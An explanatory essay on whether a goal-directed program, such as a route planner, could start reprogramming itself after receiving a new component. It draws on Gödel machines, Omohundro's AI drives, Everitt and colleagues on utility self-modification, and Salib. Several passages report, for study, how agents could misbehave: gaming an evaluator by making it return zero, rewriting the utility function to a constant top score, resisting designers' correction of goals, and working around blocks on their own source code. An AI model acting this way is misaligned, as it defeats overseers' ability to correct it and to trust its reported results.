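# Could a goal-directed AI program become self-programming after receiving a new code component, and how likely is it?

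## What the question asks, and the terms it needs

A computer program is self-programming if it writes new code for itself and then runs that code in pursuit of a goal. A common claim in fiction, sometimes also made seriously, is that a program with one fixed goal could start doing this after receiving a new component, meaning a piece of added code such as a library, a tool or a plug-in. Without anyone intending it, the program begins to rewrite itself and act for itself across all kinds of tasks. This is possible in principle, but the probability is negligible for conventional software written to do one job. That estimate doesn't apply to agents built on models that already write code, because they have much of what the claim requires before the component arrives.

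### Programs as data

A computer's memory holds numbers. Some stand for data, such as a price or a street address, and others stand for instructions, such as "add these two values" or "continue from location 5,000". Both are kept in the same kind of storage, so a program that can write to memory can in principle write instructions too. Compilers and operating systems depend on this. A compiler reads a programmer's text and outputs instructions, and an operating system copies a program into memory as data before the processor runs it as code.

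The people who designed the first such computers expected programs to change themselves routinely. *Reconsidering the Stored-Program Concept*, by Haigh, Priestley and Rope, discusses the 1945 design for EDVAC, which circulated under John von Neumann's name. In that design, a program could end a loop or step through a table of values only by altering its own instructions. Von Neumann limited these changes, however. One bit in each word of memory marked the word as instruction or data, and a write to an instruction could replace only the address inside it. A program could change where an "add" fetched its number from, but it could not turn the "add" into a "jump". Later designs dropped the restriction.

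A program that changes its own code is neither new nor a sign of intelligence. At Manchester, where a stored program first ran in 1948, people immediately saw the benefit of a program being able to alter itself while running, according to the University of Manchester's *Stored-program Computers* (1997). Programmers rarely do this now because better hardware removed most of the need. Haigh and colleagues describe the practice as a breach of etiquette that survives mainly in systems software, such as the loader that puts other programs into memory. Many operating systems also prevent programs from running instructions stored in memory they can write to.

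### A planner with a goal

A program that plans delivery routes might receive a list of stops and a table of the distances between them. It starts with the stops in any order, swaps two of them, adds up the distances along the new order, and keeps that order if the total is smaller. It repeats this until no swap shortens the route. Ten stops can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways, and the program normally tries only a small fraction of them, so it finds a good route that may not be the best.

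The planner is a goal-directed program, meaning it chooses among actions by how well their predicted results meet a stated objective. Having a goal in this sense does not imply having wishes. The objective is a sum of distances, and the planner compares orders of stops, not versions of its own code. If the delivery firm adds a component that reports live traffic, the planner runs the same search on better numbers.

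Such a planner could change over time in at least three ways, and people often describe all of them as a program "changing itself".

- Self-modifying code changes its own instructions, whether or not the change serves a goal. The planner might check on its first run that the distance table is open, then overwrite the check so that later runs skip it. The routes stay the same and arrive slightly sooner.
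- Learning, in the usual case, changes numbers inside fixed code. The planner might compare predicted with actual journey times and adjust the average speed it holds for each road.
- Self-programming would have the planner write a new search procedure, because it expects shorter routes from it, and then run that procedure in place of the old one.

### Three levels of self-programming

The fullest attempt to define self-programming is *Approaches and Assumptions of Self-Programming in Achieving Artificial General Intelligence* (Thórisson, Nivel and colleagues, 2012), an editorial in the *Journal of Artificial General Intelligence*. It defines self-programming as a process in which a system starts with a goal and a set of available actions, then combines some of those actions into a program that it predicts will meet the goal. The designers supply the principles for making programs, and the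 system works out the details from its experience as it runs.

They leave out machine learning that only adjusts parameters, because it doesn't compose a program out of actions. They also leave out automatic translation of a specification into code, because the specification already contains everything the program will do.

Their definition is still very broad. They count any structure of actions as a "program", including a plan for the future, and they list ordinary search among the techniques that qualify. A delivery route is a structure of actions put together to meet a goal, so on this reading the planner has been programming itself since the firm installed it. That is plainly not what people worry about. The three levels in the editorial resolve this problem.

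At level one, a system builds programs only from the primitive actions it already has. The planner does this when it combines single legs of driving into a route. At level two, the system also creates new primitives. The planner might work out a standard circuit of an industrial estate and then treat it as a single move. At level three, the system can also change the principles it uses to create programs and primitives, and can even replace the programs its designers supplied. Here the planner would rewrite the swap-and-compare procedure itself.

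The claim about the new component concerns level three, or at least writing new code that the program keeps and runs. The fact that a route planner is at level one is not evidence that it is moving toward level three. Thórisson and colleagues also caution that more levels make a system more flexible but less stable and harder to analyse. Without good principles to guide the changes, they argue, a system that can program itself is worse off than an ordinary one because it has more ways to go wrong.

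### Goertzel's objection

The line between learning and self-programming is hard to draw. In *Self-Programming = Learning about Intelligence-Critical System Features*, Goertzel set out to write about self-programming in OpenCog, an architecture for general AI, and concluded that the difference is one of degree. He imagines two systems. System A is a bare platform on which separate processes can run and adapt to each other. System B has ten particular cognitive processes built into its foundations. If A runs copies of the same ten processes, the same improvement to one of them counts as self-programming in B, where the process is infrastructure, but only as learning in A, where it is content.

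OpenCog's developers could write its inference procedure either in C++, the language of the underlying system, or as a "schema", a small program that the system stores alongside its knowledge. Goertzel sees no fundamental difference between OpenCog revising the C++ version and revising the schema, provided it could revise both.

His remedy is a measure with no sharp boundary. For a feature *x* of a system, over a period *T*:

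self-programming(*x*, *T*) = amount of learning about (*x*, *T*) × intelligence-criticality(*x*, *T*)

A feature is intelligence-critical to the extent that changes in it help predict changes in the intelligence of the whole system. In the route planner, the stored speed for one side street would score close to zero, while the rule that decides which swaps to try would score high. The formula is hard to apply because it needs a way to measure the intelligence of a system and of its near variants. Goertzel points to a formal definition of intelligence but says it is not a practical test. He is also ambivalent about whether the notion of self-programming matters much.

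The objection does seem to defeat any line based on where a change is stored, but it is weaker against a line based on what the change can express. Whatever values the planner puts in its table of road speeds, the fixed code around the table can only turn them into an order of stops. A file that spells out a procedure for the planner to follow step by step has no such limit. Some real systems fall between these two cases. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes EURISKO, a program of the early 1980s that held its own problem-solving rules as objects it could edit and test, so changing its data also changed its method.

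### Three test cases

A just-in-time compiler translates a program into machine instructions while the program is running, and often retranslates the parts that run most often to make them faster. The processor then runs the new code, so this is self-modification in a broad sense, but the new code must give the same results as the old. Goertzel notes that "self-modifying code" usually refers to this sort of change, which improves efficiency without changing the output. The compiler is not self-programming, because the source program already determines what the new instructions must do.

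Neural network training is a more contentious case. A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers called weights. Training changes the weights step by step to bring the outputs closer to the desired ones, but leaves the code that does the multiplying and adding unchanged. This is learning under the editorial's definition. It could still score very high on Goertzel's measure, because little in the system affects its intelligence more than the weights do. Ren and colleagues likewise count an agent's updates to its own model as one of two main routes to self-improvement. Training is probably best treated as learning, though the weights of a large network can come to hold something like procedures, including procedures for writing code.

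The remaining case is an agent that edits its own source file. Such an agent is built on a language model, a large neural network that has learned from a great deal of text, including program code, to continue a given text. The model by itself only produces text, so developers make it act by surrounding it with an ordinary program called the scaffold, which holds its prompts, memory and tools, and the control loop that feeds results back to it. A frozen model is one whose weights stay fixed, though its scaffold may change. Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026) hypothesize in *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* that changes to the scaffold alone can widen what an agent can do. They compare the frozen model to a craftsman's hands and the scaffold to the workshop, where better tools let the hands do more but don't make them more dexterous. They have not run the experiment that would test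 this hypothesis.

In some of these agents, the scaffold is a collection of source files that the agent can open. *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (2026) describes such a set-up, with a fixed language model and a scaffold that changes from one generation to the next. SICA, a coding agent discussed in *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026), modifies its own codebase with basic file-editing tools. This is self-programming by any of the definitions above, although the designers built SICA to do it. It reaches level three because the agent can replace code that its designers wrote.

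### Spontaneous, dormant, emergent

That last point is why the claim needs the word "spontaneous". A change is spontaneous if the designers did not intend it and no user asked for it. For example, a program with a bug may write past the end of the memory set aside for its data and overwrite its own instructions, after which it usually crashes. This change is spontaneous, but it is not self-programming because it serves no goal.

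A dormant ability is one that a system already has but does not use until a prompt, a tool or a surrounding program triggers it. For example, a language model may be able to write good code but have no way to save a file. If it is then given a file-writing tool, it may seem to have gained the ability to program, when the tool only lets it save code it could already write.

Emergence, by contrast, means a behaviour of the whole that no part was written to produce. The claim needs it if nothing suitable was dormant. The most direct argument that self-programming could emerge is in Pissanetzky's *Emergent inference, or how can a program become a self-programming AGI system?* (AGI is artificial general intelligence). He proposes that programs can appear as a side effect of a process that aims at something else. His worked example has ten tasks and nine rules of the form "this task comes before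 that one". A search looks for the orderings that keep linked tasks as close together as possible. The two best orderings do this equally well, and both keep the same two groups of three tasks together, although the search was not instructed to find groups.

The grouping is a real but modest result, because each group is a chain that the rules already contained (b before e, e before g), and a person chose the quantity that the search minimises. Pissanetzky reports larger exercises in reorganising software, and says that turning the resulting structures into a program "should be straightforward". He conjectures that the process amounts to a complete general system. The example supports the idea that blind minimisation can produce unplanned structure, but it falls well short of a self-programming system.

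But Pissanetzky also argues that a program does not contain its programmer's ability to program, just as a record captures a song but not the singer's ability to sing. This seems right for the route planner but is less convincing for language models, which have learned from programmers' output and do write programs. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues cite a report by the AI company Anthropic that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's production codebase as of May 2026.

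### Three claims in one

The question combines three claims: that the program changes its own code, that it does so to serve its own goal, and that it becomes general. A narrow system handles one kind of task, while a general one can take on tasks very different from those it was built for. Pissanetzky's examples of narrow systems are the chess computer Deep Blue and the quiz-playing computer Watson. Each beat its creators at its own game, but he doubts that either could learn checkers, as its creators could.

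There is plentiful evidence, going back to the 1940s, that programs change their code. To do so in pursuit of a goal, a program must also have some way of producing a change, judging that the change serves its objective, and keeping it. The phrase "its own goal" is ambiguous. A planner that rewrote its search to find shorter routes would still be serving the goal the firm gave it. Acting "for itself", in the sense of taking up a new goal, would be a further step, and the ability to write code does not by itself give a program a new goal.

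A program can change its own code, and the change can serve its goal, without the program becoming general. A planner that rewrote its search a thousand times, and kept only the versions that gave shorter routes, would most likely end up as a very good route planner, because that process selects only for shorter routes. The probability of the whole claim is the probability that the program changes its code, times the probability that the change serves its goal given that it happens, times the probability that the program becomes general given both. If any of these is close to zero, so is the product, and for the planner the last one looks close to zero. The difficulty is different for an agent built on a language model, because the model could already handle a wide range of tasks before anyone added a component. Any generality the agent shows afterwards may therefore owe little to the new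 code.

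## What a new component must supply before a program can reprogram itself

A route planner that receives a live traffic feed keeps planning routes. To program itself, it would need six parts, and the new component would have to supply any it lacked. The planner could build on its existing search, which proposes orders of stops, measures them and keeps the shorter ones, but that search works only on routes, not code.

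- The running program must call the component. Code on a disk does nothing until some instruction passes control to it, and without that call the other five parts make no difference.
- The program must be able to write to code that will run later. A component that can write only to a log file might produce an excellent search routine that no processor ever executes.
- There must be a generator, the part that proposes changes to code. Without one, a program can have full permission to rewrite itself and nothing to write.
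- There must be an evaluator, the part that judges whether a proposed change is an improvement. Without one, a program can change but has no tendency to get better. Some computer viruses rearrange their own code to escape detection while their underlying algorithm stays the same, which Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, classes as self-modification without improvement.
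- There must be retention, which keeps the changes that passed so that later changes build on them. Without it, the planner might find a better routine on Monday and load the old one from disk on Tuesday.
- The program's goal must feed the evaluator. If the evaluator rewards shorter code, the planner will end up with short code, whatever happens to the routes.

An evaluator can assess a change before it runs, after it runs, or both, and Thórisson and colleagues classify existing techniques this way. Genetic programming, which breeds programs by random variation and selection, scores a program after running it, while a search through possible states evaluates a plan beforehand. The timing matters more when a program edits itself, because a bad edit can disable the code that would have detected it. The obvious precaution is to test the edit on a copy of the program first.

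### Four versions of the planner

Suppose the delivery firm buys a library that can write and edit program code. Whether the planner can then reprogram itself depends on how the firm connects the library to it. The four versions below have different parts.

| Part | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner calls the component | no | yes | if it picks the action | yes |
| Can write to code that runs later | no | no | yes | yes |
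| Generator | no | for numbers only | yes | yes |
| Evaluator | no | for numbers only | no | yes |
| Retention of what passed | no | for numbers only | no | yes |
| Goal feeds the evaluator | no | for numbers only | no | yes |

In version A, the firm installs the library, but no line of the planner calls it. Even if the library can write an entire new planner, the existing one goes on swapping stops and adding up distances as before. Its code doesn't change, so no change can serve its goal, and it is no more general than it was. None of the three claims in the question is true of it.

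In version B, the planner calls the library only for a function that tunes numbers. The function tries different values for how many random starting orders the planner searches from, measures the resulting routes and keeps the best value. If 40 starts give shorter routes than 10, the planner uses 40 from then on. This is a complete loop of proposing, testing and keeping, and it serves the goal, but it can change only numbers. Version B therefore meets none of the claims, which are about code. Yampolskiy calls this sort of tuning weak self-improvement. He writes that it is common and well understood, and that after the easy early gains it is unlikely to make the algorithm fundamentally more capable.

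Version C is closest to the fictional story. "Edit my search routine" joins the planner's list of actions, next to "swap stops 3 and 7". The planner picks actions by the distance it predicts, and it has no means of predicting what an edit would do to the distance. What it does next depends on how its programmer handled a missing prediction:

- If a missing prediction counts as "no change", an edit leaves the total where it was. The planner accepts only smaller totals, so it never edits itself.
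- If the planner also accepts ties, it will sometimes edit itself blindly.
- If the program stores a missing prediction as zero, editing looks like a route of zero kilometres, which beats every real route. The planner then edits itself at every opportunity until an edit breaks it.

Under the first rule, which is how the planner already works, version C meets none of the claims. Under the other two, it meets only the claim that the program changes its code. An edit might shorten the routes by chance, but most arbitrary edits to a working program have no effect or make it worse, and version C has no way to determine which edits to keep.

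Giving the planner a way to predict the effect of an edit would be difficult. Thórisson and colleagues argue that a system can't reprogram its own architecture without understanding what each building block does when it runs, and that large blocks are harder to inspect and model than small ones. A search routine that the planner holds as one compiled block would therefore be hard for it to understand well enough to edit.

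Version D tests changes instead of predicting their effects. The library copies the search routine, edits the copy, runs both routines on last month's deliveries with the same time limit, and installs the copy only if it gives a smaller total distance. An early edit that is likely to succeed makes the routine reverse the whole stretch of route between two stops instead of swapping the two stops. If every road is as long in one direction as in the other, a reversal changes only two legs of the route, whereas swapping two widely separated stops changes four, so the planner can remove a crossing without disturbing much else. Later edits have to beat the best version so far, so improvements become harder to find. Yampolskiy gives the example of a code-optimising program applied to itself, which might gain 20% on the first pass, 3% on the second and eventually nothing.

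Version D meets two of the three claims, since the planner changes its code and the changes serve its goal. The planner still doesn't become general, because the loop selects only for shorter routes. Whether shorter routes would justify the hours of testing is a separate question.

The loop can also appear to work while failing. If the library may edit the function that adds up distances, the best-scoring edit makes that function return zero. Another edit might store finished routes for last month's deliveries without improving tomorrow's. On the first problem, *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) proves that, in its formal model, a self-modifying program can rewrite any rule held in its own source, including its evaluator, so a rule is secure only if something outside the program enforces it.

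### Why access to one's own code is cheap

Versions C and D need the program to get hold of its own code. This can seem like the mysterious step, because a program that contained a full copy of its own text would apparently have to contain a copy of the copy, and so on without end. In practice a program can often just open its own source file. It can also manage without the file, as a quine shows. A quine is a program that takes no input and prints its own source text. This is one in the language Python:

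```
c = 'c = %r; print(c %% c)'; print(c % c)
```

The text in quotation marks is a template for the whole line, with a gap at `%r`. The instruction at the end fills the gap with the template itself, in quotation marks, and prints the result. (The doubled `%%` comes out as a single `%`.) The output matches the program character for character. The program avoids an endless regress by using one piece of text both as the pattern to fill in and as the thing that fills it. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang point out that von Neumann's design for a self-reproducing machine, from the late 1940s, has the same structure, in which the machine follows a blueprint to build its offspring and then gives the offspring a copy of the blueprint.

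Quines are one case of a theorem that the logician Stephen Kleene published in 1938. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Recursive Functions* gives a useful form of it. Take any computable procedure *f*(*x*, *y*) that works on a program text *x* and an input *y*. Then there is a program *n* such that, for every input *y*,

result of running *n* on *y* = *f*(*n*, *y*)

For any procedure that operates on a program's text *x*, there is a program *n* that applies the procedure to its own text. If the procedure prints *x*, then *n* prints its own text and is called a quine. If the procedure counts the lines of *x*, then *n* counts its own lines. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang use a procedure that simulates *x* for a limited number of steps, scores the result and outputs an edited *x*, which gives them a program that simulates, scores and edits itself. Keller (2010) states informally in *The Recursion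 Theorem*, a set of lecture slides, that a program can have access to its own code.

The theorem holds in any general-purpose programming language, so a component doesn't need to supply any special feature for a program to read itself. But it proves only that such a program exists and that somebody could write it. It gives no reason to think that an existing planner will turn into one, or that the edits will be any good, since the editing procedure could be one that deletes every second line.

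Zhang, Yuan and Zhang also prove that their self-modifying program can reach any program text, but this result calls for the same caution. In the proof, the program steps through every possible string in order of length, with an evaluator that accepts everything. It would reach a particular routine of 1,000 bits, about 125 characters, only after more than 10³⁰⁰ shorter strings.

### Why judging a change is expensive

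Self-access also leads to a short proof that no program can always determine whether a given program will accept a given input. Keller's version supposes that such a program, H, exists. We can then write a program N that obtains its own text, runs H on that text, and accepts exactly when H predicts that it won't. H is wrong about N whatever it predicts, so H can't exist.

Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends this to any property that depends only on what a program computes, provided that some programs have the property and others lack it. No procedure can decide such a property correctly for every program. The Stanford Encyclopedia's examples include whether a program always returns an output and whether it adds correctly. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang apply the theorem to self-improvement. If the goal is to perform above some threshold, every evaluator that always finishes will accept some programs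 that fall short or reject some that meet the goal.

Rice's theorem concerns all possible programs and unlimited inputs, so it limits the planner less than it might seem to. The firm only needs to judge one edit on a limited number of deliveries, and it can do that fairly well by running the edit. But testing takes computing time, and the results can be misleading. If one test takes half an hour and one edit in a thousand helps, each improvement takes about 500 hours of testing, and a good score on last month's deliveries still doesn't guarantee shorter routes next month.

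### The Gödel machine

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a theoretical program whose evaluator would never accept a bad change. The program may rewrite any part of its own code, but only after proving that the rewrite is worthwhile. Schmidhuber named it after Kurt Gödel, the logician who built mathematical statements that refer to themselves.

The initial program has two parts that run side by side. One is a problem solver, which can be any existing method, however mediocre. The other is a proof searcher, which reasons from axioms, meaning statements that it takes as given. There are six kinds of axiom:

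- how the hardware moves from one state to the next;
- what rewards the machine can receive and what its actions cost;
- what is known about the environment;
- the ordinary rules of arithmetic, probability and handling text;
- the machine's initial state, including its own program;
- the utility function, which expresses the goal as a number, typically the total reward expected over the rest of the machine's life.

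Including the machine's own program in its axioms isn't circular because, as Schmidhuber notes, software can contain a program that prints the software. A quine, a program that prints its own source code, illustrates this.

His first example is almost the route planner. The machine receives a network of points joined by edges of various lengths and must find a round trip through all of them within a time *T*. Its only reward, at time *T*, is 1 divided by the length of the best trip found. While the solver looks for trips, the proof searcher tries out short programs that generate proofs. They can extend a proof only by adding an axiom, a valid inference or a direct observation of the machine's own memory, which rules out false steps as long as the axioms are true. Such a program can also place a candidate rewrite in a reserved part of memory. *The New AI*, a shorter account of the design,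 notes that this candidate normally does not run, so for most of its life it is like the uncalled library in version A. It runs only if the searcher proves a statement of this form:

*u*(switch to the rewrite at time *t*₁) > *u*(do not switch at time *t*₁)

Here *u* is the utility and *t*₁ is a moment slightly in the future, which leaves time to check the proof. If the machine finishes the check before *t*₁, it switches to the rewrite, which may replace the solver, the proof searcher or both. Schmidhuber also allows a variant with ≥ in place of >, so that the machine accepts any change that provably does no harm. Version C, by contrast, could accept ties without proof that they were ties.

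Schmidhuber calls these rewrites globally optimal because the proof must compare switching now with continuing to search, which may lead to a better rewrite later. A proof that switching now has higher utility therefore also proves that it is better than waiting for any alternative the searcher would find. The ordinary planner has no such guarantee, because it stops at the first route that no single swap can shorten.

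But the guarantee is relative to the axioms and the utility function. The theorem assumes that the goal can be written as a formal utility function and that the axioms don't contradict each other, but consistent axioms can still be false. If they state that every bridge is open, the machine can correctly prove that a rewrite is best and then send vans to a closed bridge. If the utility function counts only distance, the machine can prove that a rewrite is worthwhile even though it ignores the drivers' working hours.

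The design also bears on whether a self-programming program would come to act "for itself". A Gödel machine can replace its utility function, and so its goal, only if it proves that the replacement is better by the current one. Even flawless self-programming can also narrow what the machine is able to do. In Schmidhuber's example, endlessly repeating one simple action earns the most reward, so the machine may delete most of its own software, including the proof searcher.

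### Why the proofs are out of reach

Some useful rewrites have no proof. Gödel showed that any consistent formal system that includes arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, and Schmidhuber accepts that his machine must ignore improvements whose value it can't prove. He doesn't think this is a serious objection, since humans can't prove the value of those improvements either. He also points out that Rice's theorem concerns infinite classes of functions, while a real machine faces a limited number of events. Some proofs, he argues, are easy. To prove that doubling the speed of a subroutine is worthwhile, the machine only has to show that the time saved outweighs the small loss from making the change. It doesn't have to calculate the exact utility of changing the code or of leaving it alone.

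Finding a proof in time is the greater practical problem. Schmidhuber's searcher gives longer proof-generating programs a smaller share of running time. With 64 possible instructions, a program of 50 instructions gets a share of 1 in 64⁵⁰, so the search takes about 10⁹⁰ times as long as running that program alone, unless a shorter program also finds the proof. His efficiency theorem ignores this factor as a constant. The machine could in principle speed up its own searcher, but it would first have to find the proof that allows the change. Its designers could supply useful theorems in advance, but Schmidhuber leaves open which ones a practical machine would need. Yampolskiy judges exhaustive methods in general to be theoretically optimal but not computationally feasible.

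Better theorem-proving software would shorten the search for a proof, but it wouldn't supply missing axioms. To prove that a rewrite shortens real journeys, the planner needs true formal statements about traffic and, if the software is built on a trained neural network, about the network's behaviour. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), which uses tests on coding tasks instead of proofs, gives the example of adding a testing tool to a coding agent. The tool may not help, because its effect depends on the task and on how the underlying model was trained, and a tool designed for one set-up may confuse the agent in another.

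### Delivered and emergent behaviour

One could object that this analysis is beside the point because the component might contain a complete self-improver. Suppose the firm buys what it takes to be a traffic plug-in, but the plug-in includes the whole loop of version D. Within a week, the planner is running code that nobody at the firm wrote. This is possible, since anyone who can build version D can package it as a plug-in.

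But in that case the plug-in delivered the behaviour, so the behaviour did not emerge. The plug-in's makers wrote the generator, the evaluator and the retention, and they intended the result even if the firm didn't. A hidden self-improver would still be a serious problem for the firm. One way to check where the behaviour came from is to install the same plug-in in a different program. If that program also starts rewriting itself, the explanation is the plug-in, not a change in the planner. By the same standard, the Gödel machine's ability to rewrite itself is delivered, because its designer supplies the proof searcher and the axioms, although nobody chooses the particular rewrites.

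Adding a new component to an existing program might not work. Thórisson and colleagues expect little success from adding the machinery a system uses to manage its new knowledge to an architecture designed on other assumptions. For example, a plug-in that expects readable source files cannot work with a planner available only as compiled code.

In an intermediate case, self-programming can emerge by accident. Suppose the plug-in can edit, test and save code, and is meant to tune a different product. To compare versions, it calls any function named "score". The planner happens to have a function of that name, which returns the length of a route, and the plug-in happens to treat lower scores as better. The planner now rewrites itself in service of its own goal, though nobody intended it to. Chance had to supply only a matching function name and a matching scoring direction. If the generator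 or the evaluator were missing as well, chance would have to assemble working code.

The component might also be a connection to a language model. The planner could then immediately use the model to propose code for many kinds of task, but it would still need a way to save, test and run that code. Any generality the planner showed would come from the model's training through this connection.

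## Whether a goal-directed program has a reason to rewrite itself

A planner could have every part it needs to reprogram itself and still never do so. A program that chooses its own actions edits its code only when it ranks the edit above the alternatives, such as planning the next route. Here, "having a reason" to edit just means ranking the edit highest.

### Omohundro's argument

The best-known argument that nearly every advanced system would have such a reason comes from Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*. He claims that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless something explicitly counteracts them. The drive to self-improve comes first, and the argument for it has four steps:

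1. The system has a goal, and it takes the actions it believes are most likely to meet that goal.
2. Changing its own software or hardware is one such action, and some changes would serve almost any goal for the rest of the system's existence.
3. The system can look ahead and see that a change would have this effect.
4. Therefore the system will look for such changes and make them.

This argument does not depend on what the program's goal is. In *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), the transcript of a talk on the paper, Omohundro applies it to a chess-playing robot. He also says it applies equally to systems built from neural networks, theorem provers or genetic algorithms.

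The route planner has a goal in the weak sense that step 1 requires. Omohundro has in mind a stronger sense, in which a system consistently maximises expected utility, and he argues that other systems will come under pressure to become like that. His example is an agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis. It could keep travelling in a circle, spending money on every leg, and a competitor could profit from this. But no competitor exploits the planner in this way, and Omohundro notes that economics and evolution correct only the faults that rivals currently exploit. He expects a self-improving system to remove all its possible faults, but this applies only to a system that is already improving itself, so it can't explain why one would start.

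Step 2 is the most intuitive. *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, from If Anyone Builds It, argues that people can probably achieve whatever they want better by making themselves smarter. Omohundro pointed to a human self-improvement industry then worth $8 billion. That shows many people pursue self-improvement, but many others have goals, know that practice would help and don't practise. *Challenges to the Omohundro–Bostrom framework for AI motivations* (Häggström, 2018) lists "the messy case of human motivations" as one of four places to look for weaknesses in the theory. Even a change that serves a goal can take more effort than it is worth, depending largely on how long the system will use it.

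Step 3 excludes most existing software. The planner looks ahead, but only at routes. Omohundro anticipates this problem and replies that systems without good models of themselves will be strongly motivated to build them. His reply works for a system that already represents itself as something it could study. A planner that models only stops and roads does not represent its own code, so it cannot rank learning about that code above planning the next route.

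Even if the first three steps hold, step 4 requires the edit to be better than every other use of the same effort, after allowing for what could go wrong. Omohundro expects systems to "deliberate quite carefully before self-modifying", because a change that subtly altered a system's goals would, judged by its current goals, make it behave badly for the rest of its existence. But he doesn't think barriers would stop a capable system that had a reason to change itself. It would treat a block on its source code as another problem to solve, perhaps by building a separate program to do the computations it couldn't do itself.

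### The planner's sum

Suppose that each route plan costs the planner 10,000 search steps. A better routine would cost 4,000 steps per plan, and finding that routine would cost 50,000. Over *n* plans, the totals are

keep the old routine: 10,000*n*

find and use the better one: 50,000 + 4,000*n*

The edit takes 50,000 steps and saves 6,000 steps per plan, so by the ninth plan it has saved more steps than it used. Over 1,000 plans, it saves a net 5.95 million steps.

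Whether the planner makes the edit depends on what its model includes. A planner that counts only the present plan compares 10,000 steps with 54,000 and keeps the old routine. It makes the same comparison every morning, so it never edits, even if it makes a thousand plans. A planner that counts future plans will edit if it expects at least nine. A planner whose model doesn't contain its own code can't make the comparison, however large the saving, because finding a better routine isn't among its options.

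A planner may also give future plans less weight than the present one. If each plan has a fraction γ of the weight of the one before it, the saving over an endless series of plans is worth at most 6,000 / (1 − γ) steps. This exceeds 50,000 only if γ is above 0.88. A planner that discounts each successive plan by 10% would make the edit, but one that discounts by 20% would not, even if it ran forever.

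The calculation also assumes the search will succeed. If spending 50,000 steps gives the planner only a one-in-ten chance of finding the better routine, the expected saving falls to 600 steps per plan and the break-even point moves to the 84th plan. With a one-in-a-thousand chance, it moves to the 8,334th. Either someone has to supply these estimates or the planner has to make them itself, and a program that has never edited itself has little to base them on.

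Saving search steps must also help the program reach its goal. If the goal is to minimize total distance and the planner has all night to compute, a faster routine that finds the same routes doesn't help. If the vans leave at six and the planner often runs out of time, it can use the saved steps to find shorter routes. So better code serves almost any goal only when computing time is scarce or the new code finds better answers.

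### Three ways to value a future self

The planner's sum assumes that the goal stays the same after the edit. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) examines what happens when the goal might change. In the paper's model, an agent acts on the world at every step and also chooses either its next policy (the rule that turns everything that has happened so far into an action) or its next utility function. The paper assumes the agent can make any such change at any time, which deliberately overstates what a real program could do.

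The result depends on how the agent values an action. The paper defines three value functions, which differ in two respects: whether the agent scores the future with its present utility function *u*ₜ or the one it will hold next, *u*ₜ₊₁, and whether it assumes that later actions will follow its current policy or the policy it is about to install. In simplified form:

hedonistic: value = expected [*u*ₜ₊₁ + γ × value of going on with the current policy]

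ignorant: value = expected [*u*ₜ + γ × value of going on with the current policy]

realistic: value = expected [*u*ₜ + γ × value of going on with the new policy]

As before, γ is the discount on the future. The ignorant and realistic agents also use *u*ₜ to score all later steps, while the hedonistic agent scores each step with the utility function it will have by then.

| Agent | Attitude to changing itself | Main risk |
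|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | seeks it | cares only about its own survival |
| Ignorant | indifferent | damages itself |
| Realistic | makes only harmless changes | resists correction |

For the hedonistic agent, the best action is to install a utility function that returns 1, the top score, whatever happens. Every later step then scores 1, and the discounted total reaches its maximum of 1 / (1 − γ). Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with a chess program that submits its moves as text and finds a bug that lets it submit a command to change its utility function instead. After that it has a perfect score and no reason to play chess. The agent therefore has a motive to modify itself, but that motive is unrelated to improving its abilities.

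The ignorant agent can change itself by accident because it predicts its future as though it will keep following its present policy, whatever it does now. Suppose two actions have the same effect on the world, except that one also overwrites the agent's policy with nonsense. The agent predicts the same future for both and values them equally, so it may choose either. The paper also counts a Mars rover that drives into a rock and wrecks its computer as having modified itself. Software that treats itself as separate from the world it acts on is typically ignorant in this sense, and the route planner fits that description. If one of its actions happened to overwrite its code, its calculations would not count that for or against the action, so any improvement would be luck.

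The realistic agent recognises that a changed policy will choose its later actions, and it judges the results by its current goal. Everitt and colleagues prove that if its first policy is optimal by this standard, every policy it later adopts will do just as well by the original goal. Their proof shows that, at each step, a new policy that would do worse in some situation lowers the value of the action that installs it, so an agent that picks the best action won't install it. A realistic chess program would leave the bug alone, because a successor with a guaranteed perfect score would win fewer games.

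This supports Omohundro's claim that systems will protect their goals, provided they foresee the effects of a change and judge those effects by their present goal. It is much weaker evidence that they will look for better code. The theorem assumes an agent that already acts optimally, and the model ignores the time and resources that thinking uses. Such an agent gains nothing from a faster search routine, whereas the planner had reason to use 50,000 steps to get one only because its existing routine was poor. Everitt and colleagues want to allow changes that save computing time, and give this as one reason not to penalize self-modification in itself.

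A realistic agent may have reasons to remove parts of itself. If designers make it take occasional random actions so that it keeps learning about the world, those actions usually lower its expected utility, and it may rewrite itself to stop taking them. If its utility function is supposed to change as it learns what people value, it has a reason to stop that learning and keep its current function. It will also resist designers who try to correct a badly specified goal.

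### Salib's argument that AIs would decline

Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, draws a more surprising conclusion from the importance of keeping one's goal. People who worry about advanced AI argue that a very capable system could pursue almost any goal, that most goals give it reasons to gather resources and avoid shutdown, and that nobody yet knows how to make it share its creators' goals, a task known as alignment. Salib, a law professor, points out that all of this applies equally when the creator is an AI. An AI that could build a better version of itself would therefore usually have good reason not to. (He allows that "fear" and "reasons" may be metaphors when applied to programs.)

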